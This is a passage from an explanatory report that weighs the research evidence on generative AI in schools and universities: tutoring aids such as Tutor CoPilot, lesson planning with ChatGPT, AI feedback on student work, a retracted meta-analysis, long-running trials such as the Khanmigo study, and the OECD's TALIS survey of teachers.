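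The evidence for the redesign has a bigger gap, because both groups took the new version of the course and no group used ChatGPT in the old one. The study therefore can't show that the oral defences and paper exams prevented any harm, although they are sensible precautions. The rewritten assignments may also have dated quickly, because the models of late 2026 can complete far harder programming tasks than those of 2024.

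### Guidance or the product?

The four studies differ in what the teachers or researchers controlled, and in what they compared.

| Study | When the chatbot came in | What it could supply | What students did without it | What differed between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | From the start of each supervised session, with a set prompt | Explanations, exercises and feedback, with no firm block on answers | The final test and school exam | The whole programme |
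| Indonesia | During research and argument mapping, after training | Information, supporting facts and counterarguments | Delivering the speech | ChatGPT or a search engine, plus the training |
| United Kingdom | Before writing | Up to five short ideas | Writing the story | The number of ideas on offer |
| Programming course | During practical assignments | Help with code, on tasks it could not complete directly | The oral defence and paper exam | Use of ChatGPT |

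These studies don't show that guidance matters more than the product. To test that, researchers would need to compare an ordinary chatbot with an educational tool, each with and without a teacher's guidance. None of these studies even has a group that used the same chatbot unguided. In Indonesia, both groups worked from the same script and the main difference was the tool, so that result is, if anything, evidence that the product matters.

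The Turkish trial is also hard to reconcile with the claim. Its teachers controlled the topic, the problems and the timing, but not the help that GPT Base could give, and only the students who used GPT Base fell behind. Contractor and Reyes's result with ordinary AI suggests that guidance isn't always necessary either.

Guidance is also hard to separate from the product, as it is with study modes, because the Nigerian prompts in effect turned Copilot into an educational tool. GPT Tutor's rules were built in, but the Nigerian students could override their prompts' instructions with a single message, so the programme depended on a teacher noticing when they did.

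The four cases support a narrower claim, that students can learn from a supervised programme built around an ordinary chatbot. The Nigerian trial is the best evidence for this, and its budget shows that much of the work was done outside the chatbot. The pilot cost about $32,000, or $48 per student, not counting electricity and school buildings. Copilot was free, and more than half of the money went on developing the materials, training the teachers and paying their stipends and transport.

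## AI help for tutors and teachers

Generative AI can also help students indirectly, by advising their tutors or teachers. The OECD's main example is Tutor CoPilot, a Stanford University tool that suggests what an online maths tutor could say next. Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) tested the tool in a randomised controlled trial in an American school district, reported in *Tutor CoPilot*. They found that students were 4 percentage points more likely to pass a short test at the end of a session if their tutor had the tool.

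### What the tutor saw

The students were in grades 3 to 6, at schools with many low-income families, and had scored below grade level on the previous year's state test. During the school day, they worked with tutors from the company FEV Tutor through text chat and a shared whiteboard. The trial lasted two months from late March 2024.

The researchers gave a randomly chosen half of the tutors an extra button on their screens. Pressing it sent GPT-4 the lesson topic and the last ten chat messages, with names removed, and GPT-4 drafted a reply. The tutor could send the draft, edit it, ask for another or pick a different strategy, such as a worked example or a simpler question.

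Suppose a student writes that 1/4 + 2/4 = 3/8. FEV's tutors often answered mistakes with stock messages such as "Please try again." Tutor CoPilot might instead suggest that the tutor ask how much of a pizza one quarter and two quarters make together. The tutor would still have to judge whether that question suited the student.

The researchers based GPT-4's instructions on experienced teachers' spoken explanations of how they would respond to students' mistakes. The OECD says in its overview that the developers fine-tuned GPT-4 on observations of good teachers, but Wang and colleagues describe giving the model instructions, not retraining it. Another school system could therefore adapt the method fairly easily, and the researchers have published the prompts.

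The trial is also smaller than its best-known figures suggest. The OECD reports 900 tutors and 1,800 students, which is roughly how many tutors the researchers assigned and how many students the district put forward. Only 783 tutors and 1,013 students took part in a session, and Wang and colleagues give the totals as more than 700 and 1,000 in their November 2025 revision.

### What the students gained

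Each session could end with an "exit ticket", a brief test on the day's topic that students had to pass to move on to the next lesson. Tutors could not help with it, so it measured learning by the OECD's definition, although only minutes after the teaching.

| Students' tutors | Passed without Tutor CoPilot | Passed with Tutor CoPilot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tutors | 62% | 66% | 4 percentage points |
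| Lower-rated tutors | 56% | 65% | 9 percentage points |
| Less experienced tutors | 61% | 68% | 7 percentage points |

The OECD's overview swaps the last two results, giving 9 for less experienced tutors and 7 for lower-rated ones. The ratings came from FEV staff who had watched a sample of each tutor's sessions before the trial. Experience meant months with the company, so a new tutor could have a high rating.

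The overall gain of 4 percentage points has a margin of error of about 3 points. The researchers counted students who never reached the exit ticket as not passing, and roughly a third of the gain came from slightly more students reaching it when their tutor had the tool. Among students who took the exit ticket, the pass rate rose from 73% to 76%.

Tutors pressed the button in only about 29% of the sessions where they had it. If having the button made no difference in the other sessions, the effect where tutors used it was about 4 ÷ 0.29, or 14 percentage points. Wang and colleagues report the same figure from a fuller calculation. But it may be too high, because tutors could have reused good questions from the tool in later sessions without pressing the button.

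Students didn't rate their tutors or sessions any differently. This may be because the platform kept changing who taught whom, which gave students little chance to notice a better tutor.

### Why weaker tutors gained more

The most likely explanation is that weaker tutors had more to gain from a good suggestion. A tutor who already knows how to respond to a fraction mistake loses little by not using the tool, while a beginner might give the answer away without it. Lower-rated tutors did not use the tool more often than others, so each suggestion probably helped them more.

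The chat messages offer some support. Tutors with Tutor CoPilot asked students to explain their thinking about 10% more often and gave generic encouragement about 10% less often. But requests to explain made up only 3% of messages, so the increase was about three more requests per thousand messages. That alone seems unlikely to have produced a 9-point gain. Clearer wording may have mattered as much, since tutors told interviewers that they valued the tool's explanations, such as how a mean differs from a median. They also complained that some suggestions were "too smart" for the students' grade level.

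In the 2024 version of the paper, the researchers said the tool also made tutors less likely to give away answers, but in the revised analysis that difference is small enough to be due to chance.

The evidence that lower-rated tutors gained more is weaker than it appears in the table. The estimated benefit was about 6 points larger for the lowest-rated third of tutors than for the highest-rated third, with a margin of error of about 7 points. The tool clearly helped the students of lower-rated tutors, but it may have helped the others nearly as much.

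### Did end-of-year scores move?

The researchers found no effect on end-of-year maths scores, and hadn't expected one. They gave Tutor CoPilot to randomly chosen tutors, but the platform matched students with tutors almost at random each session, so most students had little or no contact with a tutor who had it. J-PAL's *Human-AI Cooperation to Improve Tutoring in the United States*, a summary from a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, says the study was not designed to assess end-of-year scores.

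Wang and colleagues estimated what a full year might do. With 30 sessions, a gain of 4 percentage points means 1.2 extra exit tickets passed per student. In earlier data from the same district, each exit ticket passed went with an end-of-year score 0.02 standard deviations higher, after allowing for the student's starting score:

expected gain = 30 × 0.04 × 0.02 = 0.024 standard deviations

That effect is tiny, and even so it may be an overestimate, because students who pass more exit tickets may also be more motivated or miss fewer lessons. Confirming an effect that small would take a year-long trial with about 16,000 students in total, including those whose tutors did not have the tool.

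The tool's low cost is the best argument for it. Wang and colleagues estimate the cost at $20 per tutor per year, compared with $3,300 or more per teacher for some training programmes. A small benefit can be worth having at that price. The $20 estimate is based on tutors using the tool as rarely as they did in the trial, and the cost comparison doesn't show whether training would have achieved more.

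Google's British trial on the Eedi platform, described earlier, reversed the roles. The AI drafted each reply and a human tutor checked it. Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* discusses that approach's trade-off between lower costs and students' personal connection with a tutor. Tutor CoPilot leaves more of the conversation to the tutor, which protects that connection but saves no staff time.

### Planning lessons with ChatGPT

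The OECD also cites an English trial that aimed to save staff time, reported in *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (Roy, Poet and colleagues, 2024). The trial involved 259 science teachers in 68 secondary schools and lasted ten weeks. The researchers randomised whole schools so that colleagues who shared lesson materials would be in the same group. One group used ChatGPT to prepare lessons for Years 7 and 8 (ages 11 to 13), and the other agreed to prepare those lessons without generative AI.

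In the last five weeks, a typical teacher in the ChatGPT group spent 56.2 minutes a week preparing these lessons, compared with 81.5 in the comparison group, a saving of 25 minutes, or 31%. This is a difference between two groups, although the OECD writes that teachers reduced their planning time, which sounds like a change in the same people. The saving covers only preparation for those science classes, which are only part of most teachers' timetables.

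Teachers in the ChatGPT group also had an online guide. The consultancy Bain & Company designed it with schools and charities, according to *Teachers using ChatGPT alongside a guide to support them to use it*, a statement from the Education Endowment Foundation, one of the trial's funders. No group had ChatGPT without the guide, so the trial can't show whether the guide made a difference. Teachers used both the guide and ChatGPT less as the weeks passed.

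Teachers in the trial used ChatGPT for only one or two parts of a lesson, most often to write quiz questions or find ideas for activities. A 31% time saving from such modest use is surprising. These parts of planning may be unusually slow, or the ban on AI may have slowed down comparison teachers who were used to having it. If the ban did slow them down, the trial would overstate what a teacher gains by starting to use ChatGPT.

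A panel of experts rated the quality of a sample of lesson resources from both groups without knowing who had made them or how. The ratings gave no evidence of a difference, but this does not prove that quality was equal. A good worksheet also does not guarantee a good lesson. A teacher who wrote the questions may be better prepared for students' wrong answers than one who downloaded them, and a reviewer couldn't tell that from the worksheet.

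The trial measured teachers' time, not students' learning. Its ISRCTN registration, *A two-armed randomised controlled trial investigating the effect of ChatGPT use*, lists preparation time as the main outcome. Teachers typically used the time they saved for other planning and teaching tasks or to reduce their workload. Because teachers work long hours, this is a benefit even if students learn the same amount as before.

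### AI feedback on student work

Marking takes up much of the rest of a teacher's time, and students learn more from comments that arrive while they still remember the work. The OECD's overview concludes that AI feedback matches human feedback in quality, usually when the AI has the marking criteria and examples of good answers. In a study by Chevalier, Orzech and Stankov (2024), students given GPT-4-based feedback learned about as much as those given feedback by instructors. Dai and colleagues (2024) found that AI comments on essays were longer than teachers' comments but more readable, and were slightly more likely to address how students worked and checked their progress.

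Human and AI feedback can be equally good on average and still differ. Humans and AI often disagreed about marks in Chevalier and colleagues' study, and about an essay's strengths and weaknesses in Dai and colleagues' study. A teacher could tell a student to cut a paragraph that the AI had praised. Teachers also disagree with one another, so the useful comparison is between how much an AI differs from a teacher and how much two teachers differ.

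Students tend to find human feedback more credible than AI feedback, sometimes even when they have rated the AI's comments as better. The OECD attributes this to trust and motivation, which depend on a relationship. Another reason may be that students can learn from a teacher's comments what the person marking their next essay cares about, which they may not learn from an AI's. Distrust matters because feedback has no effect if students ignore it.

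The OECD therefore recommends having AI draft feedback and a teacher check it. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) reports a randomised trial of one such system, FeedbackWriter, in a large undergraduate course. To design the system, the researchers spent a semester with five experienced teaching assistants in introductory economics, who compared their own comments with GPT-4o's for each marking criterion. Students' revisions improved, which is a gain in task performance because students could see the feedback while revising.

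The results for JeepyTA, the University of Pennsylvania's course assistant, have the same limitation. According to the OECD's overview, its feedback raised the share of students with top grades on essay assignments from about 64% to 95%. JeepyTA bases its comments on the instructor's marking criteria, and its developers first test the comments on sample essays with the instructor. The result suggests that students understood the comments and could act on them, but showing that they became better writers would require another essay written without JeepyTA. The overview also doesn't specify which students the researchers compared, so stronger students or more generous marking could explain some of the rise. When 95% of a class gets top grades, instructors also can't easily use those grades to tell who still needs help.

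JeepyTA also cut the median wait for a reply to students' questions from about seven hours to two. Students rated it about as clear and accurate as human assistants but less motivating. Ryan Baker and his co-authors helped develop JeepyTA and wrote the OECD's chapter on it, so an independent trial would be valuable.

A March 2026 account of an OECD event describes a finding that comes closer to measuring learning. In studies in sixteen courses at five universities, only about 20% of the problems identified in feedback reappeared in later assignments or courses. According to the account, this shows that students were learning and not only performing. That may be right, but the figure means little without a comparable one for teachers' feedback. Some mistakes also disappear because the next assignment gives no opportunity to make them, as when a student who misread a graph next writes an essay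 that has no graphs.

### Three ways to mark an essay

In the OECD's book, Mutlu Cukurova of University College London divides teachers' uses of AI into three types. In *replacement*, the AI does a task for the teacher. In *complementarity*, the teacher and the AI contribute different things, and the teacher stays in charge. In *augmentation*, they critique each other's judgements and produce better work than either could alone, and the teacher becomes more skilled in the process.

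Suppose Ms Novak has to mark 30 essays on whether a town should ban cars from its centre. If she uses AI as a replacement, it marks and comments on all 30, and she passes the results on to her students. She saves most of an evening but learns little about what her students misunderstood.

With complementarity, the AI flags unsupported claims in 12 essays. The teacher reads the essays, decides the marks and plans a lesson on using evidence.

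With augmentation, she gives one essay 13 out of 20 and the AI proposes 16, citing a counterargument she had overlooked. She accepts the point but notices that the student has misquoted the traffic figures, an error the AI had missed. They settle on 15. After a term of this, she spots counterarguments sooner when she marks alone.

Cukurova sets a high standard for augmentation:

quality of teacher and AI together > the better of (teacher alone, AI alone)

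Suppose a teacher's marks match an expert panel's 75% of the time and an AI's match 85% of the time. Together, they must exceed 85% to be more accurate than the AI alone. If they reach 80%, the teacher is marking better than she would without the AI, but the AI would have done better without her.

Cukurova cites an analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) of 106 experiments from many fields. In 58% of cases, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve results when the person was better than the AI at the task, and to worsen them when the AI was better. Augmentation may therefore become harder to achieve as models improve, at least for tasks with a clear right answer.

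Cukurova's best example from marking is a 2024 study by Liu and Liang, in which an AI system for grading interactive programming assignments cut marking time by 44% and raised accuracy by 6% compared with marking by hand. But the AI did worse on kinds of work missing from its training data. Cukurova's definition of augmentation also requires that the markers become more skilled, which the researchers did not test.

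Whether an AI tool complements or replaces a teacher depends on the teacher as well as the tool. Tutor CoPilot complements a tutor who rewrites its suggestions to suit a student, but it comes close to replacing one who sends every suggestion without reading it.

### Are teachers losing skills?

The OECD warns that teachers who rely too heavily on generative AI could lose skills and expertise. The argument resembles the one about students and cognitive offloading. A teacher who writes a quiz has to predict which wrong answers students will give, and writing quiz questions was among English teachers' most common uses of ChatGPT.

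There is very little direct evidence that using AI erodes teachers' skills. Cukurova cites Kosmyna and colleagues' brain-activity study, but its participants were writing short essays, not teaching, and its results are disputed even for essay writing. Guan, Zhang and Gu (2025) found that trainee teachers were anxious about how AI would change their role, which is not evidence of lost skill. Selwyn, Ljungqvist and Sonesson (2025) interviewed 57 teachers in Sweden and Australia and found that AI often created extra work because teachers had to adapt its output for their classes. Those teachers were still using their judgement, but a beginner might not know what to fix in the same output.

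The Tutor CoPilot trial could have provided better evidence. At the end of it, tutors with the tool rated their ability to recognise and correct students' mistakes about the same as other tutors did. This gives no sign of harm, but people judge their own skills poorly, and two months is a short time for skills to decline. In their revised paper, Wang and colleagues leave for future research whether beginners keep what they learn from the tool. Beginners might become better tutors by seeing hundreds of good replies, or they might never learn to write their own.

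The clearest warning comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found growths in 28% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so changes in patients or workload may explain some of the drop. Spotting a growth on a screen is also a much narrower skill than teaching. Still, the researchers measured how well professionals worked without AI after it had been introduced, which the studies of teachers have not done.

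A trial like the English one could easily include such a test. After ten weeks, teachers in both groups would plan a lesson without AI and predict the mistakes their students would make. A panel that didn't know who had used ChatGPT would then compare the results.

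## Pooled results and longer trials

Meta-analyses, which average the results of many experiments, disagree about how much ChatGPT improves learning. Several report large gains, which would mean the OECD is too cautious, but the journal that published the most cited of these has retracted it. Newer meta-analyses that count only tests taken without AI find much smaller gains. Researchers have also begun to run trials that last months instead of minutes. The OECD's evidence included few of these longer trials.

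### The most cited average and its retraction

Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan of Hangzhou Normal University published their meta-analysis of 51 studies in May 2025. They reported an average effect of 0.867 on learning performance, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 81st. Other researchers cited the paper more than 500 times, according to Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026).

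*Humanities & Social Sciences Communications* retracted the paper in April 2026. In a notice quoted by the National Education Policy Center, the editor cited "discrepancies in the meta-analysis" that undermined confidence in its conclusions. 404 Media's headline, *'Nature' Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education*, names the wrong journal, although both journals belong to the same publisher.

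The preprint *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025)* identifies numerous errors in the data that Wang and Fan took from the original studies. A second preprint by another team, *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT*, corrects for the tendency of striking results to be published more often than null ones, and finds no evidence of an effect. ChatGPT may still have an effect, but these 51 studies can't establish one.

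Ben Williamson, an education researcher, considered the paper premature, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Ben Williamson reflects on Springer Nature retracted paper on ChatGPT in education* (2026). ChatGPT was only two and a half years old when the paper appeared, which left little time to run a careful trial, let alone 51.

### How assisted tests inflate an average

Deng and colleagues (2025) reached a similar average, 0.7, from 69 studies, so the retraction doesn't settle the matter. Weidlich, Gašević and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT in education*, used that review to explain why such averages are hard to interpret. Many studies define ChatGPT use loosely, compare it with a poorly matched or poorly described alternative, and use tests with no clear link to lasting learning. Weidlich and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet confidently credit the gains to ChatGPT, and that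 the averages may be too high or too low. Gašević also wrote for the OECD's book, so these critics are not fully independent of the OECD.

A numerical example shows the problem with the tests. Suppose five equally large studies compare students who have a chatbot with students who don't, but in three of them, the chatbot group can keep using it during the test.

| Invented study | Chatbot available in the test | Effect size |
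|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 1.3 |
| B | Yes | 1.2 |
| C | Yes | 1.1 |
| D | No | 0.1 |
| E | No | −0.1 |

average effect = (1.3 + 1.2 + 1.1 + 0.1 − 0.1) ÷ 5 = 0.72

The overall average of 0.72 is calculated correctly, but it describes neither kind of study. The average is 1.2 when students are tested with the chatbot and zero when they are tested without it. If two more teams tested students with the chatbot and also found 1.2, the overall average would rise to 0.86, even though students had learned no more.

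A different problem arises when the classes being compared differ in more than their use of AI. If a teacher rebuilds a course around ChatGPT, adds group work and weekly feedback, and compares it with a colleague's lectures, the first class may do better because of the group work rather than ChatGPT. The Harvard physics trial was open to a milder version of this objection. *Color Me Confounded* (Lawson, Martella and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism in the journal that published Deng and colleagues' review.

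### What defenders of the averages can say

Neither Deng and colleagues nor Wang and Fan appear to have published a reply to these critics. The closest thing to a defence is *Does ChatGPT enhance student learning?*, a favourable summary from the University of Maine at Presque Isle. It credits Deng and colleagues with criticising the quality of the research themselves, and emphasises that effects were strongest where ChatGPT was part of regular classroom practice.

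The first point is fair. The second is open to the objection about unlike conditions, because teachers who build ChatGPT into their lessons usually change the lessons too. The argument that students will always have a chatbot, which critics could also raise against the Turkish trial, justifies measuring task performance but not treating it as learning.

A much better defence is to exclude the assisted tests and check whether any gain remains. Contractor and Reyes did this in the latest version of their paper, which includes only randomised trials with at least 50 students, an unaided test and a comparison group without AI. Fourteen trials qualified, and the average effect was 0.19 (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29), which would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. The effect is less than a third of Deng and colleagues' figure, but about twice the median of 0.10 that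 Kraft (2020) found across 747 randomised trials of education programmes.

The average combines very different results. Three of the largest gains, between 0.40 and 0.67, came from trials with fewer than 200 medical or dental students. Two larger trials, of programming at a Munich university and Esperanto at the University of Nottingham, found effects close to zero. The comparisons also still differ, since the pool includes the Nigerian programme, whose students had extra study time. Only one of the 14 trials is listed with a follow-up test a week later, so the average is weak evidence of what students remember.

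*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten studies of programming students, with 1,069 participants in total, and separated the two kinds of test.

| Tests in the programming studies | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.14 | −0.18 to 0.47 |
| AI barred from the test | −0.06 | −0.36 to 0.24 |
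| AI allowed in the test | 0.76 | 0.24 to 1.28 |

This is close to the invented example. Whether students could use AI in the test explained about 45% of the variation between studies. None of the other features Maier and colleagues examined, such as course length or students' age, explained any. But only three studies allowed AI in the test, and six of the ten were not true experiments. The range for unaided tests includes Contractor and Reyes's 0.19, so the two analyses don't contradict each other. Together they make a large average gain in unaided learning unlikely, but a small one is still quite plausible.

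### The longest and largest trials

An average of short trials can't show what happens over a school year. The table lists some of the longest and largest randomised trials reported in 2025 and 2026, including the Sierra Leone trial of Google's Guided Learning described earlier.

| Tool and place | Length | Students | Comparison | Test | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khanmigo, Tennessee | Two school years | 18 middle schools | Usual remedial maths | District's standard maths test | 0.06 to 0.08 a year |
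| Tools designed by instructors, 19 universities | At least a semester per class | 7,200 | Courses without the new tools | Supervised exams without AI | 0.26 |
| Guided Learning, Sierra Leone | Eight weeks | 1,763 | Usual maths lessons | Unaided maths test | 0.26 |
| AI feedback on physics homework, China | Five weeks | 349 in two experiments | No AI feedback | Unaided end-of-term exam | 0.03 to 0.21, none significant |
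| NUMI, Tennessee | One class period | More than 6,000 | Same software without AI | Short test a week later | About 3 percentage points on one question |

The two longest trials gave very different results. Both are worth a closer look, because neither supports a simple conclusion about AI tutors.

### Two years with Khanmigo

Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, studied students in grades 6 to 8 who were behind in maths and attended small remedial groups scheduled daily for 25 to 40 minutes. Within each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two grades to practise on Khan Academy's website with Khanmigo, which gives hints and questions but withholds answers. The other grades had their usual remedial lessons, which included other practice software in 14 of the 18 schools.

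The students assigned to Khanmigo gained about 0.06 standard deviations over a school year, or 0.08 in the second year. These figures include students who had caught up and left the remedial groups. The researchers estimate a gain of 0.14 for a student who took part for the whole second year. Sal Khan, Khan Academy's founder, chose that number to "anchor on" in his blog post *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. It is a legitimate estimate of what full participation might achieve, but none of these figures isolates the effect of the AI. The gains were about what earlier research would predict from the same amount of practice on Khan Academy without Khanmigo.

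Students' limited use of Khanmigo may explain this result. According to the message logs, 96% of students tried it, but the median student wrote to it on only a third of practice days and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Just 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a reasoning step. Most of the rest were very short answers or clicks on suggested prompts. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open by default, but Oreopoulos and Low detected no change in how often students used it.

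Khanmigo didn't do students' work for them, and most students ignored it, which is almost the opposite of the over-reliance in the Turkish trial. Students may ignore study modes too, even if they leave them switched on.

Younger children used AI tutors even less. In *Access is Not Enough*, Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026) tested an AI reading tutor in two elementary school trials. Students were supposed to complete two 30-minute sessions a week, but averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in the other, according to LA School Report. Some students worked alone and others had a person to encourage them. Oreopoulos and Low report that this support increased use but did not raise achievement. Every student in these trials was assigned to the AI tutor, so the trials can't show whether the tutor was better than no tutor.

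### The same software with and without AI

The NUMI trial took place in the same Tennessee district in March 2026. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) gave students a maths platform with videos, exercises and worked solutions, and randomly assigned some of them an AI tutor as well. Because everything else stayed the same, the trial comes closer than most to showing whether a generative tutor adds anything to good older software, a question the OECD left open.

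Students with the AI tutor worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but they were more likely to get the next attempt right after a mistake. Some students had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. Among them, those with the tutor scored about three percentage points higher a week later on a question of the first type they had practised. This result was only marginally significant and was one of several comparisons, so it could easily be chance.

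The rule raised the share of students who got three in a row right on the first exercise by 28.7 percentage points, but it did not clearly improve students' scores a week later.

### Instructors who built their own tools

In the most encouraging large trial, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) asked instructors in subjects such as statistics and data analysis to design AI tools for their own courses. Allowing students to use ChatGPT for homework did not qualify. Instructors built practice tutors, coaches that asked Socratic questions, and role-plays in which students interviewed simulated business contacts. The researchers randomly assigned some classes to start using the tools immediately and others to wait at least a term.

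The trial ran over three semesters, from spring 2025 to spring 2026. The researchers compared each class with the same instructor's earlier classes in the same course:

effect = (change in exam scores in classes with AI) − (change in classes without it)

For example, if scores rose by five marks in the AI classes and two in the others, the estimated effect would be three marks. The actual estimate was 0.26 standard deviations when the researchers analysed results by class and 0.32 when they analysed them by student. The class-level estimate is safer because the student-level data leave out students in AI classes who did not agree to share their results. Its confidence interval runs from 0.02 to 0.51, so the true effect could be negligible or very large.

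The exams took place in person under supervision, without AI. Li and colleagues dropped ten class-terms (one class in one term) whose exams did not guarantee this. They had not planned that exclusion in advance, which is a weakness because the interval is so close to zero. Their reason seems sound, though, since including assisted exams would have repeated the mistake in the older meta-analyses. A bigger concern is that instructors knew which condition they were in. If they also wrote or marked the exams, as university instructors usually do, their enthusiasm could have affected the scores.

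Li and colleagues, including Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu from the Turkish trial, attribute the gain to instructors' knowledge of their own students. That is plausible, but no class received a standard AI tool for comparison. The paper overstates its contrast with earlier research by listing Fan and colleagues' essay experiment among studies with negative learning results, although that experiment found no loss of learning. It cites another randomised university trial, by Jing Liu and colleagues (2026), in which students with a tutor built into their course reportedly did worse.

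### Does it help to tell students how to use AI?

Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that tested guidance more directly, by giving all students the same AI tool and randomly varying how they were steered to use it. In four, steering students towards explanations or their own effort raised their later unaided scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In the Turkish trial, one of the four, the 0.18 difference between the two chatbots was a loss avoided rather than a gain over textbooks. *Guidance Over Adoption* (Gallegos, 2026), another of the four, tested a course-specific assistant for university econometrics and found that written guidance raised scores by 0.22. The 0.78 came from a trial with only 95 students in total.

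In the other two experiments, guidance made no detectable difference to learning. At Nottingham, written advice reduced the number of questions students pasted into ChatGPT but did not improve their exam scores. Even so, these six experiments support the OECD's emphasis on guidance better than most of its own examples do, because they compare guided and unguided use.

These results don't support every kind of guidance. The OECD recommends that students think for themselves before they turn to AI. Fischer and colleagues (2025), whose trial is among Contractor and Reyes's 14, tested a version of this advice with 334 university students in Berlin. Students who could use an AI tutor throughout a study session scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than students with only a textbook. Those who had to read alone for ten minutes first scored 0.13 higher, a difference too small to distinguish from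 zero. The trial gave no sign that waiting helped, though it may not have done any harm.

Contractor and Reyes's own experiment suggests that what students do with AI matters more. In their October 2026 revision, they report that students with AI learned more and wrote better essays, whereas an earlier version had shown little change in the essays. Students who had ChatGPT do the writing received much higher marks than the control group, but that advantage was gone when they wrote unaided a week later. Students who used it for explanations kept more of their gain in test scores. However, probably fewer than ten students had ChatGPT do the writing, and they had chosen to use it that way.

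Software can also guide students by choosing their next problem. The Hechinger Report describes a five-month Python course in which all the high school students had an AI tutor, but some received problems matched to their progress while the rest followed a fixed order. The first group did better in the final exam. The researchers equated the difference with six to nine months of schooling, though the tutor's inventor admitted this was "not a perfect estimate". The trial is evidence for adapting the order of problems, but not for the chatbot, since both groups had it.

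### Missing students and newer models

Some studies with encouraging results are missing a lot of data. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports a gain of 0.33 for British students who revised for science exams with a tutor called Medly instead of revising as usual. But 31% of the 929 students who took the first test did not take the second, and more dropped out from the comparison group than from the Medly group. Other studies are too small to be conclusive. Economists at UMass Amherst found similar exam results in a class of 29 that could use AI and a class of 28 that could not, but a comparison of that size could detect only a very large difference.

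Many of the trials also tested old models. At least six of the 14 in Contractor and Reyes's average used GPT-4 or an older model. Their own experiment used GPT-4o, a later model, and the Sierra Leone trial used Gemini's Guided Learning, which Google launched more than two years after GPT-4. The 19 universities did not all use the same model, but the dates make it very likely that most of the tools ran on a newer model than GPT-4. Khanmigo began with GPT-4 in 2023, but Khan Academy may have changed the model during the two-year trial.

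The main difficulty in Tennessee was getting students to ask for help, and better models will not necessarily solve that. Khan Academy has since redesigned Khanmigo to start automatically during practice, but too late for the trial to test the change.

### Thirty months of homework in China

The longest study of ordinary chatbot use, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months, but it was not a randomised trial. According to PPC Land, generative AI raised homework scores by 18% and cut homework time by about a third, while scores in closed-book exams fell by 20%. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that the researchers also estimated longer-term losses in entrance exams.

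This is the Turkish pattern on a much larger scale and over a longer time. Contractor and Reyes report that the losses were concentrated among students who finished their homework fastest, and that AI users did just as well in exams as other students if they spent as long on their homework. That fits cognitive offloading, since a student who asks for an explanation still has to spend time understanding it. But the students chose how to use AI, and those who rushed may already have been losing interest in school.

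## How teachers use AI, what worries them and who has been trained

Several of these trials suggest that students learn more from AI when someone guides how they use it. Teachers can give that guidance only if they know the tools, but in 2024 most had little experience with them. An average of 36% of lower secondary teachers in OECD countries had used AI in their work in the previous year, and almost 40% had attended training that covered it. Both figures come from the OECD's *Results from TALIS 2024* (2025), the main report on its international survey of teachers and school leaders. The data are two years old, but no newer survey compares as many countries.

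### How the OECD surveyed teachers

The OECD received answers from about 280,000 teachers and school leaders in 55 education systems, mostly countries but also a few regions such as Shanghai. In each country, the organisers randomly picked about 200 schools and then 20 teachers in each, according to an OECD (2025) press release. Unless stated otherwise, the results below are for lower secondary teachers, whose students are mostly aged about 12 to 15.

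The OECD's averages give every country equal weight, so Iceland, with about 2,000 lower secondary teachers, counts as much as the United States, with 1.2 million. The share of all teachers who used AI could therefore be higher or lower than 36%. The 36% average also covers only 27 OECD members, because Germany, the United Kingdom and several others did not take part. *Using Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Education International, the global federation of teachers' unions, gives an OECD figure of 41%, which may include countries outside the organisation.

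Teachers answered yes if they had used AI to teach or to help students learn at any time in the previous 12 months, so someone who tried ChatGPT once counted the same as someone who used it every day. The OECD defined AI broadly, as the ability of computers to do things that people have usually assumed only a human mind could do. That definition covers speech recognition and software that adjusts exercises to a student's level, as well as chatbots.

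In the editorial of the *Digital Education Outlook*, Mathias Cormann nevertheless writes that 37% of teachers "already use generative AI". The extra percentage point, which also appears on the OECD's web page for the book, is trivial, but the word "generative" matters because nobody asked teachers about generative AI specifically. The OECD acknowledges this in the book's overview and infers from the tasks teachers described that most of them meant generative tools. That is reasonable, since a teacher who gets a lesson plan from AI is probably using a chatbot, but the share who used generative AI may still be lower than the share who used any AI.

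All the answers are teachers' own accounts. The OECD warns that people may misremember, interpret a question differently from one another, or give the answer they think looks best. To look good, teachers may overstate their use of AI if their government promotes it, or hide it if their colleagues regard it as cheating.

The results for four places also carry a warning because too few of the selected teachers took part: New Zealand (32%), Norway (39%), the Netherlands (42%) and the Canadian province of Alberta (46%). The OECD publishes their results but leaves them out of its averages. The United States, at just under 50%, was rated "poor" but is included in the averages. In Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Japan, more than 95% took part.

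School News' *New Zealand teachers use AI more than most OECD countries* reported that 69% of New Zealand's teachers used AI, the third-highest figure in the survey. The true share could be anywhere from about 22%, if none of the teachers who didn't respond used AI, to about 90%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, because the survey was mostly about other topics, such as workload and pay, and few teachers would have skipped it because of AI. Still, New Zealand's third place is much less certain than Singapore's position near the top.

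### Which teachers used AI

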